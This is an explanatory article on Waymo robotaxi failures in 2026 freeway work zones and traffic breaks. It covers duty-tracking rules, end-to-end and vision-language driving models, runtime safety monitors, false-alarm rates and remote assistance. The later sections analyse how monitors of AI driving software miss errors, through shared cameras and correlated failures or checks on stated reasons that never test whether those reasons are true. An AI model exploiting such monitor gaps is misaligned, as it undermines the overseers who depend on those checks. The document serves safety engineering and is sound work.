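On Friday, 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break on northbound Interstate 280, near John Daly Boulevard, so that debris could be removed. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes, so that nobody can pass and a gap opens up ahead of them.

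A driverless Waymo came up to the patrol cars and tried to get round them. *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* (Potter) describes video of the car edging towards an opening and hesitating before an officer swerved into the gap. The Waymo also briefly used the shoulder, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that the Highway Patrol confirmed several officers used their vehicles to block the car, which then stayed behind them with the other traffic. The agency said it had not been in touch with Waymo about the incident. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later cited the case when it restricted Waymo's freeway driving, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

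Unlike the hidden officer, the patrol cars were in view, but a traffic break closes lanes that look open. A single patrol car weaving across four lanes, each 3.7 metres wide, might move sideways at 1.5 metres a second. It would take about 7 seconds to go from the middle of one outside lane to the middle of the other, and another 7 to come back. Each outside lane would be empty for about 10 seconds at a time. A planner that checked only whether a lane was clear at that moment would find a new opportunity to overtake on every sweep.

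It is unclear which kind of failure occurred on Interstate 280. The Waymo may have detected only some slow vehicles with a space beside them, without recognising a traffic break. Or it may have recognised the break but given it too little weight against the delay. Its hesitation would fit nearly equal penalties for ignoring the break and for being delayed, but it would also fit a classification of the scene that kept changing as the patrol cars moved.

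Waymo's other November recall is weak evidence of a recognition failure. Tiền Phong reports that between 1 October and 6 November, eight cars failed to correctly identify freeway lanes closed with cones, patrol vehicles or work vehicles. The traffic break happened on the last day of that period and involved patrol vehicles, so the car in that incident may be one of the eight.

### Rules that last until something ends them

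Many duties in traffic law last for a period, and temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, is an established way to write them precisely. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) uses it to express motorway rules from German law, an international convention and court decisions, and checks the rules automatically against recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. Temporal logic has a symbol for "until", which is needed to state how long a car must wait at a school bus or a hand-controlled intersection.

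An officer's order could take either of these forms:

- whenever the car sees a stop signal, it must be stopped
- whenever the car sees a stop signal, it must stay stopped until it sees a release

Both rules give the same result as long as the officer is visible and keeps signalling. When a bus passes between them, a car following the shorter rule has no duty left, while a car following the longer one keeps waiting. In software, the longer rule needs only one stored value, which the car updates many times a second:

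duty now = new start signal, or (duty a moment ago and no end signal since)

Engineers then have to specify which events start and end each duty. The conditions below are a sketch rather than any company's design.

| Duty | What starts it | What ends it | What must not end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a school bus | Flashing red lights or an extended stop arm | Lights off and arm retracted | A prediction that the car is in the way |
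| Wait for an officer | A stop signal to the car's lane | A release, or clear evidence that police have stopped directing traffic | A blocked view or a gap in the cross traffic |
| Stay behind a traffic break | Patrol cars with lights on, weaving or holding traffic back | Patrol cars leaving the lanes or waving traffic past | An empty lane beside a patrol car |
| Keep out of a closed lane | A taper, or other evidence that the row of cones closes the lane | The end of the closure | A missing cone or a wide gap |

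The last row matters because lines of cones are mostly gaps. A car that has just passed a taper and an arrow board has good evidence that the lane beside it is closed. Software that kept that evidence for the next mile would still treat the lane as closed where two cones were missing, while software that judged each moment separately could mistake the gap for the end of the roadworks.

Storing a duty also makes the software less sensitive to flickering detections. Suppose the planner bans a lane when the estimated chance that it is closed is above 50%, and the estimate moves between 52% and 48% as cones pass in and out of view. The ban would repeatedly disappear for a fraction of a second, and a planner trying to pass a slow truck might choose a path through the lane at one of those moments. Engineers can prevent this by using two thresholds, so that the ban starts at 50% but ends only when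 the estimate falls below, say, 10%.

Storing a duty does not determine how much weight the software gives it. At the school bus, the software could have a record that the stop arm was out and still drive on if it gave more weight to getting out of the way. Ranking officers' orders above everything else would not have stopped the Austin car if the software had already dropped the order.

Memory also creates problems, because the car will sometimes remember an instruction that nobody gave. For example, it may mistake a pedestrian hailing a taxi for someone signalling it to stop. A car without memory recovers when the pedestrian lowers their hand, but a car that waits for a release signal could wait indefinitely, since the pedestrian has no reason to give one. The car can also miss the end of a real instruction, such as when a truck blocks its view of the officers directing traffic as they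 drive away.

Requiring stronger evidence before the car takes on a duty would reduce such mistakes, but the car would then miss some real orders. How much evidence to require depends on how much harm waiting could do. Staying behind a patrol car for ten unnecessary seconds does little harm, so weak evidence should be enough. Stopping in a live freeway lane because of a stranger's raised hand could cause a crash, so the car should check for a uniform, a paddle or a vehicle with flashing lights before it treats the gesture as an order.

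A time limit could keep a car from waiting forever on an order that nobody cancels, but if the car moved off automatically when the time ran out, it would repeat the May collision after a longer delay. It would be better for the car to keep waiting and ask remote assistance whether the officer is still there. However, the remote assistant may see no more than the car does, because they rely on the same cameras, and the truck blocks those cameras' view of the officer.

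## Whether models that learn or reason about the whole scene do better

Most of the fixes described so far add a rule, such as a memory for an officer's order or a threshold for treating a lane as closed. Engineers can't write a rule for every layout a road crew might use, so some developers prefer to train one end-to-end model to handle the whole scene. Axios reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi take this approach and claim such systems are capable of humanlike reasoning. Some of these models output only a path, while others first generate a written explanation of their reasoning.

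### How a model learns a path from human drivers

Imitation learning trains a model to copy recorded human driving. Each example pairs what the car's sensors recorded at one moment with the path the human driver then took. The model predicts a path, and the training software adjusts the model slightly to bring its path closer to the human's. After many repetitions, the model produces humanlike paths in scenes that resemble the recordings, without anyone having to define a cone or a closure.

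Training minimises the average error over all the examples, so rare scenes count for little. If work zones make up a share *s* of the examples, then

average error = (1 − *s*) × ordinary error + *s* × work-zone error

Suppose *s* is 0.4%, the lower of the two shares that Ghosh and colleagues found, and the model is off by 1 metre on ordinary roads and 4 metres in work zones. Halving the work-zone error would lower the average error by 0.008 metres, while improving ordinary driving by 1% would lower it by 0.010 metres. Engineers can give work-zone examples more weight, but that doesn't add new layouts.

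Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) says that end-to-end models trained by imitation are brittle in rare, dangerous situations because they have few examples to learn from and a limited grasp of causes. Nvidia was presenting its own model as the remedy, but the criticism applies to many systems.

A model can also match human paths without detecting the cones that mark a closure. When traffic approaches a closed lane, the car ahead usually merges before the recording car does, so a model that only follows the car ahead would predict the right path and score well on similar recordings. It would fail on an empty road at night, or behind a work truck turning into the closure. It is unclear how common this shortcut is in production models. Engineers can test for it by deleting the car ahead from a simulated scene, or making it drive into the closure, and checking whether the predicted path changes.

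### Training a model to give reasons first

A vision-language model is a neural network trained on images and text, so it can answer questions about a picture. Developers hope it will supply general knowledge that driving recordings lack. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. The lanes beside it may be clear, but the model can signal that the car should take another route. Similarly, a lane closed for road work may be clear of obstacles even though the car should not enter it.

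Vision-language models' general knowledge has not been enough for them to plan paths reliably through work zones. Liao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning*, tested six models on ROADWork recordings, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and the driving model SimLingo. They counted a predicted path as a failure if it was more than 50 pixels from the human driver's path on average and more than 100 pixels from it at the end. The models failed in 68.0% of cases.

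Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WorkDrive*, argue that such models detect the cones but base their reasoning on more familiar things, such as traffic lights and pedestrians. Their remedy was to train a model on explanations of roadwork scenes. ROADWork includes the human driver's path but no reasons for it, so they used AI models to write the reasons in five steps:

1. Vision software lists the objects in each frame, with their positions and rough distances.
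2. A large model receives that list, the human's path, and frames from before and after the moment in question. It picks the driver's decision from 28 categories, such as merging left.
3. The large model picks the causes using only frames up to that moment, so that it can't cite something that happened later.
4. It joins the decision and its causes in a sentence with "because".
5. GPT-5.2 grades the result out of 10, and the researchers discard anything below 8.

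GPT-5.2 both wrote and graded the explanations that got the best results. A person who checked 100 explanations agreed with its pass-or-fail decision on 92 of them. Even a good explanation is an AI model's account of why someone drove as they did, and the driver may have had other reasons.

The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to output a reason, one of five steering actions and a path, in that order. The model generates each part from everything before it, so the reason can influence the path. A final round of reinforcement learning rewarded the model when the path's curve matched the stated steering action, whether or not the path was correct.

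| Model | Path error (pixels) | Paths that hit an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, no work-zone training | 19.44 | 21.55% |
| GPT-5.2, no work-zone training | 16.09 | 17.43% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no work-zone training | 18.05 | 19.03% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B trained on paths | 12.10 | 14.66% |
| With reasons added | 11.87 | 12.34% |
| With a stated steering action added | 11.01 | 11.49% |
| With reinforcement learning added | 10.68 | 7.03% |

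Training on work-zone paths alone produced about four-fifths of the total reduction in path error. Adding reasons reduced the error by only another 2%. Reasons that a weaker model wrote without the list of objects didn't reduce it at all. But the full method halved the share of paths that hit an obstacle, compared with training on paths alone.

The test used 2,032 frames from 110 clips, so many of the frames show nearly the same scene. Every city appeared in both the training and test data, so the test didn't measure how the model would do in a new city. As with the WorkIng planners, a path that passes between two cones into a closed lane may not count as a collision.

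### Predicting the edge of the work zone

A model can also learn without language that cones mark a closure. The planner from Sahu and colleagues predicts the work-zone boundary as well as the path. They trained it mostly on simulated scenes, then had it drive through 76 simulated work zones, each in clear weather, fog and a storm.

They compared it with SimLingo, which has about 40 times as many parameters, and with TransFuser++, another end-to-end model. The driving score for each route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 that falls with each infraction. These results cover the 211 routes on which every model had a valid result when the researchers froze the comparison:

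| Model | Driving score | Average route completion | Full successes | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary planner, camera and lidar | 64.4 | 87.0% | 34.3% | 47 |
| SimLingo | 59.3 | 74.0% | 37.4% | 71 |
| TransFuser++ | 26.1 | 50.2% | 1.5% | About 244 |

The boundary planner's lead over SimLingo is not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 points in SimLingo's favour to 13 points in the planner's. SimLingo had no training on these work zones and still had more full successes. The systems also controlled speed differently. The boundary planner used hand-written braking rules based on a separate lidar, with a target speed of 8.9 metres per second (20 mph). So the comparison shows that a small model can compete with a much larger one in work zones, but doesn't isolate the benefit of predicting boundaries.

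The planner did much worse in unfamiliar simulated towns. Its F1 score for work-zone boundaries, which combines the share of real boundaries found with the share of predictions that were correct, fell from 0.72 to 0.16. In one of those towns, lowering the confidence required to report a boundary from 0.30 to 0.03 raised the score from 0.08 to 0.36 without changing the predicted curves. The model had located many of the boundaries but assigned them too little confidence.

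On a real night-time recording held out of training, the planner scored 0.99 for paths but only 0.55 for work-zone boundaries. It could match the human's path while often missing or misplacing the boundary. The researchers note that the real paths had simpler shapes than the simulated ones. When the path is that simple, getting it right is weak evidence that the model has recognised the closure.

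### Adding a general model to separate modules

*Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (Martinez-Sanchez, Maquiling and colleagues, 2026) describes software that keeps separate modules and adds a vision-language model to them. The software works out whether a car is outside, approaching, inside or leaving a work zone, and reads temporary speed limits.

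A detector first scores each camera frame for signs, cones, work vehicles and workers. If the score is above 0.45, a model called CLIP also scores how well the whole picture matches the phrase "active construction site". The software combines the scores and smooths the result over time:

smoothed score = 0.3 × current score + 0.7 × previous smoothed score

To prevent flickering, the software uses two thresholds, 0.70 for entering a work zone and 0.45 for leaving. In a test of the components, the detector alone raised 12.3 false alarms an hour, compared with 4.2 for the full system.

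On 490 hand-labelled ROADWork sequences, the system detected 96.5% of the stretches inside work zones, and 68.7% of its detections were correct. But a detection counted as correct if it overlapped a real stretch at all. On average, the system registered entry 4.7 seconds too early or too late. At 65 mph, a car covers about 450 feet in that time, more than half of the 780-foot taper described earlier.

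Smoothing probably explains little of this error. If the current score jumped from 0 to 1, the smoothed score would pass 0.70 within four frames, or about 0.3 seconds at the system's usual 15 frames a second. The rest of the error must come mainly from recognising the zone too early or too late, or from disagreement about where it begins, which the researchers say is often ambiguous. The system is better suited to warning drivers that they are in a work zone than to keeping a car out of a particular lane.

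### When the same scene has different rules

A model that reasons about a scene also has to know the local rules. Turning right on a red light, for instance, is usually legal in the US but generally prohibited in Japan. *GEODRIVE-BENCH* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) tested this knowledge with 5,053 multiple-choice questions about scenes in China, India, Japan, Singapore, the UK and the US. The models had to infer the country from clues such as licence plates.

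One model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered 97.0% of the perception questions correctly for the US but only 16.4% for Japan. Adding the relevant rule to the prompt raised its score for Japan to 82.4%. In many of these scenes, the model had apparently detected the important objects but did not infer what they required of a driver. Software makes the same kind of error in a work zone when it detects the cones but does not recognize that they mark a closure.

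Supplying the rules in the prompt creates a new risk, because accuracy fell noticeably when the researchers gave the models a rule that didn't match the scene. A car that loaded the wrong region's traffic rules might follow them even when they conflicted with the signs in front of it. Training the rules into a model worked better, raising another model's overall accuracy from 61.0% to 77.3% without any rules in the prompt and making it less sensitive to mismatched rules.

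Asking the models to reason in words before answering lowered overall accuracy for five of the seven, with Qwen3-VL-8B falling from 58.8% to 50.5%. These results show that reasoning in words doesn't make up for not having learned the relevant rule. They don't contradict the small benefit in *WorkDrive*, which trained its model on reasons tied to detected objects and to a path.

Qwen3-VL-8B also answered 47.2% of the questions correctly with no picture. Ma and colleagues explain that cautious answers, such as slowing down or yielding, are often right whatever the scene. A correct answer is therefore limited evidence that a model has interpreted the scene correctly. The benchmark covers only open models with up to about 12 billion parameters, and none of its questions requires a model to drive.

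### Four objections and the developers' replies

A correct explanation may not determine the path. In *WorkDrive*, the path's direction matched the model's stated steering action in only 80.2% of cases before reinforcement learning. Afterwards it matched in 100%, but 7% of paths still hit something. If the stated action is to go straight, a path straight into a closed lane passes this check. The reward also compared the path only with the stated steering action, so it did not require the stated reason to be true.

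Nvidia directly trains its model to make its actions match its stated reasons. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that reinforcement learning improved the consistency between reasons and actions by 37%, and improved the quality of the reasons by 45%, as graded by another AI model. A more convincing test would be to change the reason from "cones close the right lane" to "the right lane is open", keep the picture the same, and see whether the path changes. Researchers could also remove the cones from the picture and check whether both the reason and the path change.

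Vision-language models can also overlook objects or describe ones that aren't there, as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out. The car could then stop for a closure that doesn't exist, or drive towards a road crew because the model missed a real one. Jiang and colleagues used their list of detected objects to catch false descriptions in the training data, but the finished model doesn't receive that list while driving.

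Waymo's response is to pair the language model with a second network. Waymo (2024) presented a research model, EMMA, that went directly from sensor data to a path. In the system Waymo described a year later, a separate network combines camera, lidar and radar data alongside the language model, and a decoder uses the output of both to generate the car's path. A diagram in Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, includes "rationales" among the information that passes between these parts. Using both limits the damage from an imaginary object, but the decoder could also give too little weight to a correct warning about a closure.

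A model's answer can arrive too late at freeway speed. On a desktop graphics card, SimLingo took 727 milliseconds per answer, during which a car at 65 mph travels 69 feet. The boundary planner took 11.3 milliseconds on the same card, during which the car travels about one foot. Liao and colleagues' method, which retrieves rules and code written for similar past failures, took 0.58 seconds. A fine-tuned model in their comparison took 17.9 seconds, enough time for the car to travel about a third of a mile.

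Nvidia reports that its reasoning model has a delay of 99 milliseconds when run in a car, during which a car at highway speed travels about 9 feet. Waymo considers vision-language models too slow for real-time control and too weak at spatial reasoning, so it uses faster networks for immediate reactions. It also trains smaller models, which can run on board, to copy larger ones.

How much a model's speed matters depends on when the evidence appears. A car that detects the first warning sign of a textbook freeway closure has nearly a minute to interpret it, so even a slow model can help. If a truck hides the cones until the last two seconds, a 727-millisecond delay uses up more than a third of that time.

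The remaining objection is that in tests on recorded video, the car's choices don't affect what happens next. Suppose a model always steers 0.3 metres too far to the right. In a recording, each prediction starts from the human driver's position, so the error stays at 0.3 metres. On a road, ten such errors in a row could take the car 3 metres to the right, which is most of a lane. Waymo makes a similar criticism of replayed recordings and says it relies on simulations in which traffic responds to its car.

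### Recordings, simulation and roads

The evidence from recordings supports training on work zones much more strongly than reasoning in words. It also counts against rigid modules being the main cause of these errors, because large models without such modules planned poor paths through work zones until researchers trained them on suitable examples. Liao and colleagues cut the average path error to about a third of the earlier models' by retrieving explicit rules and code, which is closer to adding rules than to replacing them. They also took a real vehicle to 15 work zones, but they tested their method on data collected there, so this is also evidence from recordings.

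*Alpamayo-R1* reports that, in simulation, its reasoning model left the road 35% less often than a version that output only paths, and had 25% fewer close encounters. These are Nvidia's own figures and are not specific to work zones. The simulations by Sahu and colleagues are more relevant, but even the model with the most full successes failed on more than 60% of the routes. Their baselines were also end-to-end models, so the results don't show whether a good modular system would have done worse in the same work zones.

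Nvidia reports successful tests on urban roads, and Waymo has said since December 2025 that its system includes a vision-language model. Yet Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes in the spring of 2026 and again in the autumn, when three drove into a closure on US 101 near Burlingame, according to CBS News. Waymo hasn't said what part the language model played in those entries. Owners' complaints about Tesla's software suggest that cars run by end-to-end models can drive the wrong way too.

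## Why the car keeps going after it has made the error

A self-driving car can cross a row of cones in two seconds and then stay in the closed lane for much longer. In its letter acknowledging Waymo's June recall, NHTSA (2026) says the software may let a car enter a closed construction zone and may let it keep driving there. At 65 mph, a car that detected its error within a second and braked firmly would stop about 400 feet past the cones. If it kept driving for 20 seconds, it would cover about 1,900 feet and might pass the whole crew.

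### Elliot Slade's ride

Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding back to San Francisco on Highway 101 one night in May 2026. He told Johns that about five minutes into the journey, the car reached a construction zone and tried to merge into other lanes, then went through the cones and "sped up straight away". A highway patrol car chased it, with someone shouting "Stop Waymo". Charles's *Waymo Passenger Documents Terrifying Ride As Robotaxi Flees Police* quotes posts on X in which Slade wrote that the car reached highway speed and swerved around huge trucks. Moneywise's *‘We’re going to die right here in the Waymo’* reports that the episode lasted 20 seconds. The car left the construction zone by itself, took an exit and stopped in a residential neighbourhood.

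Miami Herald's *Waymo Freeway Robotaxis Paused After Rider Says Trip Turned Terrifying* dates one post 19 May, so this incident may have been one of the seven Bay Area entries of 18 May. Slade was frightened, and nobody can check the speeds and timings he gave without the car's logs. It is also unclear when Waymo's staff became involved. Slade wrote on X that "a remote operator or something" told the couple to keep their seatbelts on just before the car crossed the cones, but Moneywise reports him saying that a Waymo representative came on the line after the car stopped. Both could be true, especially if the first voice was a recording.

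If Slade's account is right, the car's object detection was still working, because the car steered around trucks. The acceleration makes sense if the software had classified the lane as open, since a car that has been stuck trying to merge would normally return to freeway speed once it had an empty freeway lane ahead. Or the software may have recognised the closure and sped up to get out of it. Engineers could tell which from the logs, which should record whether the software had classified the lane as open.

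### Evidence that arrives after the entry

Once a car is in the wrong place, its sensors can pick up evidence of the error that was missing or ambiguous before, but each piece can also be explained without assuming the car made an error.

| Evidence | Error it suggests | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The row of cones is now on the other side of the car | Closed-lane entry | The cones divide two open lanes |
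| The lane is empty while traffic crawls in the next one | Closed-lane entry | The other lane is queuing for an exit |
| Workers on foot and parked trucks | Closed-lane entry | The crew is working on the shoulder |
| Headlights approaching, apparently in the same lane | Wrong-way driving | The road bends, and the lights are on the other carriageway |
| The backs of signs | Wrong-way driving | The signs are for traffic going the other way |
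| Sirens behind the car | Either | Police are chasing someone else |

Software that considers these clues one at a time can dismiss all of them. Suppose the chance of a closure starts at 1 in 1,000, and each clue is five times more likely to appear in a closed lane than in an open one. A single clue raises the chance to only about 0.5%, but five independent clues raise it to about 76% if the software combines them.

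The software may also use its conclusion to interpret the evidence. If it has classified a closed lane as open, it may then classify the cones as a divider between open lanes and a parked work truck as a slow vehicle to overtake. The scene then looks like ordinary traffic, which seems to confirm that the lane is open. Engineers can reduce this problem by making the software keep "closed lane" as a possibility and calculate how well each explanation fits everything it has detected.

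Once the car has passed the taper, the arrow board and the closure signs, the software can use them only if it has stored what they indicated.

### Checks that run while the car drives

A runtime monitor is a separate check that raises an alarm when the car's behaviour or its sensor data looks wrong. It doesn't have to drive the car, so it can be much simpler than the software it checks.

Some monitors compare different descriptions of the same road. For example, a monitor that checks sensor data against the stored map can raise an alarm when there are cones in a lane that the map lists as clear, but it would also do so when the car was passing the closure correctly. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) compares the objects that several perception models report in a zone around the car, whose size depends on speed and steering. It raises an alarm if their results differ by more than a set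 tolerance, and the car can then switch to a more cautious mode, such as a lower top speed. This would help if one model missed a worker, but not if every model located the cones correctly and none of the software inferred that they closed the lane.

Other monitors are designed to detect unfamiliar input. One common method trains a neural network to compress and rebuild images of ordinary roads. The network rebuilds unfamiliar scenes badly, so a large difference between the original and rebuilt images triggers an alarm. Floodlights and paving machines might trigger it, but an empty lane behind a row of cones looks much like any other freeway lane. An unfamiliar scene, such as a truck carrying a boat, can also be harmless.

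A monitor can also learn to predict collisions. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) trained one on data from several parts of Baidu's Apollo driving software in simulated highway and city driving. The system finds the monitor's mistakes, generates similar scenarios, and retrains the monitor on them. At a threshold where 5% of safe frames caused a false alarm, the monitor detected up to 37.8 percentage points more of the dangerous frames. It took 2.49 milliseconds to run, and its median warning time was between 2.8 and 4.2 seconds.

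A car traveling at 65 mph can stop for a stationary truck under firm braking if it has 4.2 seconds of warning, but with 2.8 seconds it would hit the truck at about 22 mph. A car speeding along an empty closed lane, however, may not be about to hit anything, so a collision monitor could correctly give no warning until workers were close.

Rule checks address this by testing whether the planned path enters places where the car must not go. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) introduced faults into a planner, including some that sent the vehicle towards restricted zones without necessarily causing a collision. A monitor that looked ahead only for immediate driving risks detected none of the faults, and the rate of restricted-zone violations was 0.31, the same as with no monitor. Another monitor, which checked whether the vehicle was currently breaking a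 mission rule, detected 41% of the faults but lowered the violation rate only to 0.29, a difference within the margin of error. It probably often raised the alarm only after the vehicle had reached the zone.

The paper's own method predicts where each command would lead and rejects any that would later break a rule. It completed more missions than the driving-risk monitor did. The method can enforce a rule against entering a closed lane only if the software has recognised the closure.

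For models that state their reasons, a further check is to compare the reason with the planned path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested this on cases that people had labelled and found that 7 of 9 unsafe paths were inconsistent with the stated reason, as were 19 of 91 safe ones. Inconsistency was therefore a warning sign, but only 7 of the 26 inconsistent cases were unsafe. The automated monitors worked better when they had information about the lanes. Without it, one monitor rejected a small adjustment because the car moved about 3 metres sideways, although it had stayed in its lane. This check, like the reward in *WorkDrive*, doesn't require the stated reason to be true.

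### Five real errors in 500,000 trips

Unsafe paths made up 9% of the cases in that test, but they are far rarer on the road. Even a good monitor will therefore raise many more false alarms than real ones.

Waymo told CBS News that it serves more than half a million trips a week. As an illustration, suppose that a fleet makes 500,000 trips in a week, that 5 of them include a serious error of this kind, and that a monitor catches all 5. Suppose also that it raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the other trips. The week then produces about 500 false alarms and 5 true ones:

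share of alarms that are real = 5 / (5 + 500) ≈ 1%

The 5 errors and the 0.1% are invented, but a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per trip would be hard to meet. If a trip lasts 15 minutes and the monitor checks the scene ten times a second, it makes 9,000 checks. If the checks were independent, each could have a false-alarm rate of only about 1 in 9 million. Successive checks see nearly the same scene, so the real requirement is looser, but still far stricter than the false-alarm rate of 5% of frames at which Cheng and colleagues report their results.

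Raising the alarm threshold would reduce false alarms but might also cause the monitor to miss some of the 5 errors. A better option is to use the monitor only where errors are likely. Suppose 2,000 of those trips pass a closed freeway lane, and all 5 errors happen there. The same 0.1% rate would then produce about 2 false alarms alongside 5 true ones. This requires a way to detect that a closure is near. Closure data from a road agency could provide it, as could a row of cones, even if the software can't identify which lane the cones close.

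The operator could also require a second check to confirm each alarm. If that check confirmed 90% of the real errors and 1% of the false alarms, about 5 false alarms and 4 or 5 true ones would remain each week. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes.

### What the car should do when the alarm sounds

A driverless car that can't safely continue is supposed to reach a stable, stopped state called a minimal risk condition. In a work zone, the safest place to stop depends on whether the car has really made an error or is responding to a false alarm.

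| Response | If the car is in a closed lane | If the lane is open |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | The error ends, but the car may block work vehicles or stop among workers | A stopped car stands in fast traffic |
| Slow down | Workers have more time to get clear, but the car is still in the closure | Traffic behind has to slow down too |
| Leave at the next exit | The car passes more of the work zone, and the exit may be closed | The passenger has a short detour |

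Stopping in a live freeway lane is very dangerous. A driver going 65 mph who notices the stopped car from 300 feet away needs about that distance to brake, not counting reaction time. With 500 false alarms a week, if many came on freeways, automatic emergency stops could easily cause more crashes than the errors they were meant to end.

A car that really is in a closed lane has much less traffic behind it, so stopping is safer there than in an open lane. Crews often leave an empty stretch between the taper and the work area, which is a good place to stop. A car that stopped further along could be in the path of a reversing truck.

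A stopped car can also affect other people's driving. Waymo said its car that entered the closed San Francisco on-ramp in April 2024 had stopped in "a safe location, out of the traffic lane". But other cars followed it in, and people then moved the cones and a construction sign to let traffic through, according to a witness quoted by The San Francisco Standard.

Slowing is the best first response in most cases, because it helps if the alarm is right and usually does little harm if it is wrong. Under firm braking, a car needs about 300 feet to stop from 65 mph but only about 45 feet from 25 mph. A slower car can also collect more evidence per foot travelled. The car shouldn't drop straight to 25 mph while the lane might still be open, but it could slow moderately at first, then further as the evidence for a closure grew. Waymo's June remedy also slows the car when it may be in a construction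 zone. Slowing isn't always enough, though. Waymo's flooding recall involved cars that detected water and slowed but didn't stop.

Leaving at the next exit, as Slade's car did, works if the exit is close and open. If the exit is a mile away, the car spends nearly a minute in the work zone at 65 mph, or about two and a half minutes at 25 mph. Stopping before reaching the crew would usually be better in that case. Crossing back through the cones would be quicker, but the car would have to merge from low speed into fast traffic.

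Wrong-way driving leaves less time. Two cars heading toward each other, each traveling at 65 mph, close a gap of 1,000 feet in about five seconds, less time than either needs to stop. The car should brake hard and steer for the nearest shoulder if it is clear.

Any response that involves moving depends on the software being right about the car's surroundings. Moneywise describes the GM robotaxi that hit a woman and then dragged her 20 feet while pulling over to get out of traffic.

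### The same fault in many cars

All the cars in a fleet run the same software, so their errors tend to cluster, as they did in Phoenix in April and in the Bay Area in May. Suppose 10 cars pass each of 1,000 closures, and 10 of those 10,000 passes result in an error. If the errors were independent, about ten crews would each meet one stray car. If one unusual layout caused an error every time, a single crew would meet all ten. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but the second is much more dangerous for that crew.

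The three autumn entries near Burlingame were another cluster, all on 5 November (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the eight closed-lane entries between 1 October and 6 November involved both fifth- and sixth-generation systems. New hardware therefore didn't remove the problem, which suggests a cause in the software or training that the two generations share.

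Cars in a fleet can also all respond badly to an alarm in the same way. During a major power outage in San Francisco in 2025, driverless cars stopped at dead traffic lights and in the middle of intersections, according to Police1. When many cars stop at once, they can block a district.

A backup check also helps less when it fails for the same reasons as the system it checks. Suppose the driving software misses 1 closure in 1,000, and a monitor misses 1 in 100. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss the same closure once in 100,000 closures. Now suppose that half of the software's misses happen because a truck hides the cones, and that the monitor uses the same cameras, so it misses those closures too. Both then miss about 1 closure in 2,000, which is 50 times as often.

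Besides sharing cameras, two checks may receive the same list of detected objects, rely on the same map, or have been trained on the same recordings with few night-time closures. Cheng and colleagues write that, in monitors generally, hand-written rules cover only the hazards engineers specified, while learned monitors depend heavily on their initial training data.

A monitor is more useful if it relies on different evidence from the driving system. A car can detect a siren even when its cameras don't have a clear view of the cones, so a pursuing patrol car could alert a car that had missed the whole closure. Waymo's June remedy improved its cars' response to emergency vehicles in work zones but, according to NHTSA's copy of the recall report, the improvement applies "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone". A car that hadn't recognised the zone might not respond any better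 to the siren.

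## How operators find out about violations

In its June recall report to NHTSA, Waymo wrote that a company committee met about the seven Bay Area entries the day after they happened, but did not explain how it learned of them. The committee began reviewing the first Phoenix entry nine days after it happened, when there had already been five more. Waymo may have known about the first entry and treated it as a one-off, or may have found it only by searching old recordings after the other five.

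### When the car asks for help

Remote assistance may be the fastest way for operators to learn of a violation, because staff can respond while the car is still on the road. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives an unusual road closure as an example of when a person's judgment might help one of Aurora's driverless trucks. It was a reply to Senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven companies about their remote staff on 3 February 2026. The next day, Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate committee that some of the company's remote agents work in the Philippines (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

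At Waymo, the car initiates contact with an agent. Head of operations Ryan McNamara wrote in Waymo's letter to Markey that agents do not watch cars to spot trouble. The software sends a question in an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed, and a free agent with the right training answers. The agent may check whether the cabin is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle. An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before the answer arrives.

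The software keeps control throughout and can reject the advice. Zoox, another robotaxi company, describes a similar arrangement in its own letter and adds that its staff can see what the software detects and what it plans to do next.

Tesla gives its robotaxi staff more control over the car than Waymo does. They too wait for a request from the software or a passenger, but according to Tesla's letter they can then change the car's path and nudge it forwards or backwards, among other things. As a last resort, they can drive it directly at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but said in February that it had never used it outside training. Tesla's extra control may help staff get a car out of a closed lane, but it doesn't help them discover that the car is in one, because they cannot connect to cars at will.

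In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026). That is one agent for every 43 cars, though not all the cars drive at once. This staffing provides 11,760 agent-hours a week for over 400,000 weekly rides, or at most about 1.8 minutes per ride on average. A California bill, SB 1246, would limit how many vehicles one remote operator can monitor, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*.

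### The question the car doesn't ask

If a car classifies a closed lane as open, nothing prompts it to request help. Suppose the software requests help whenever it estimates the chance of a closure at between 20% and 80%. In the earlier example, two distant orange shapes and half a sign raised the estimate to only about 5%, so the car would drive in without requesting help. The Phoenix cars that missed the ramp-closure signs probably failed in a similar way.

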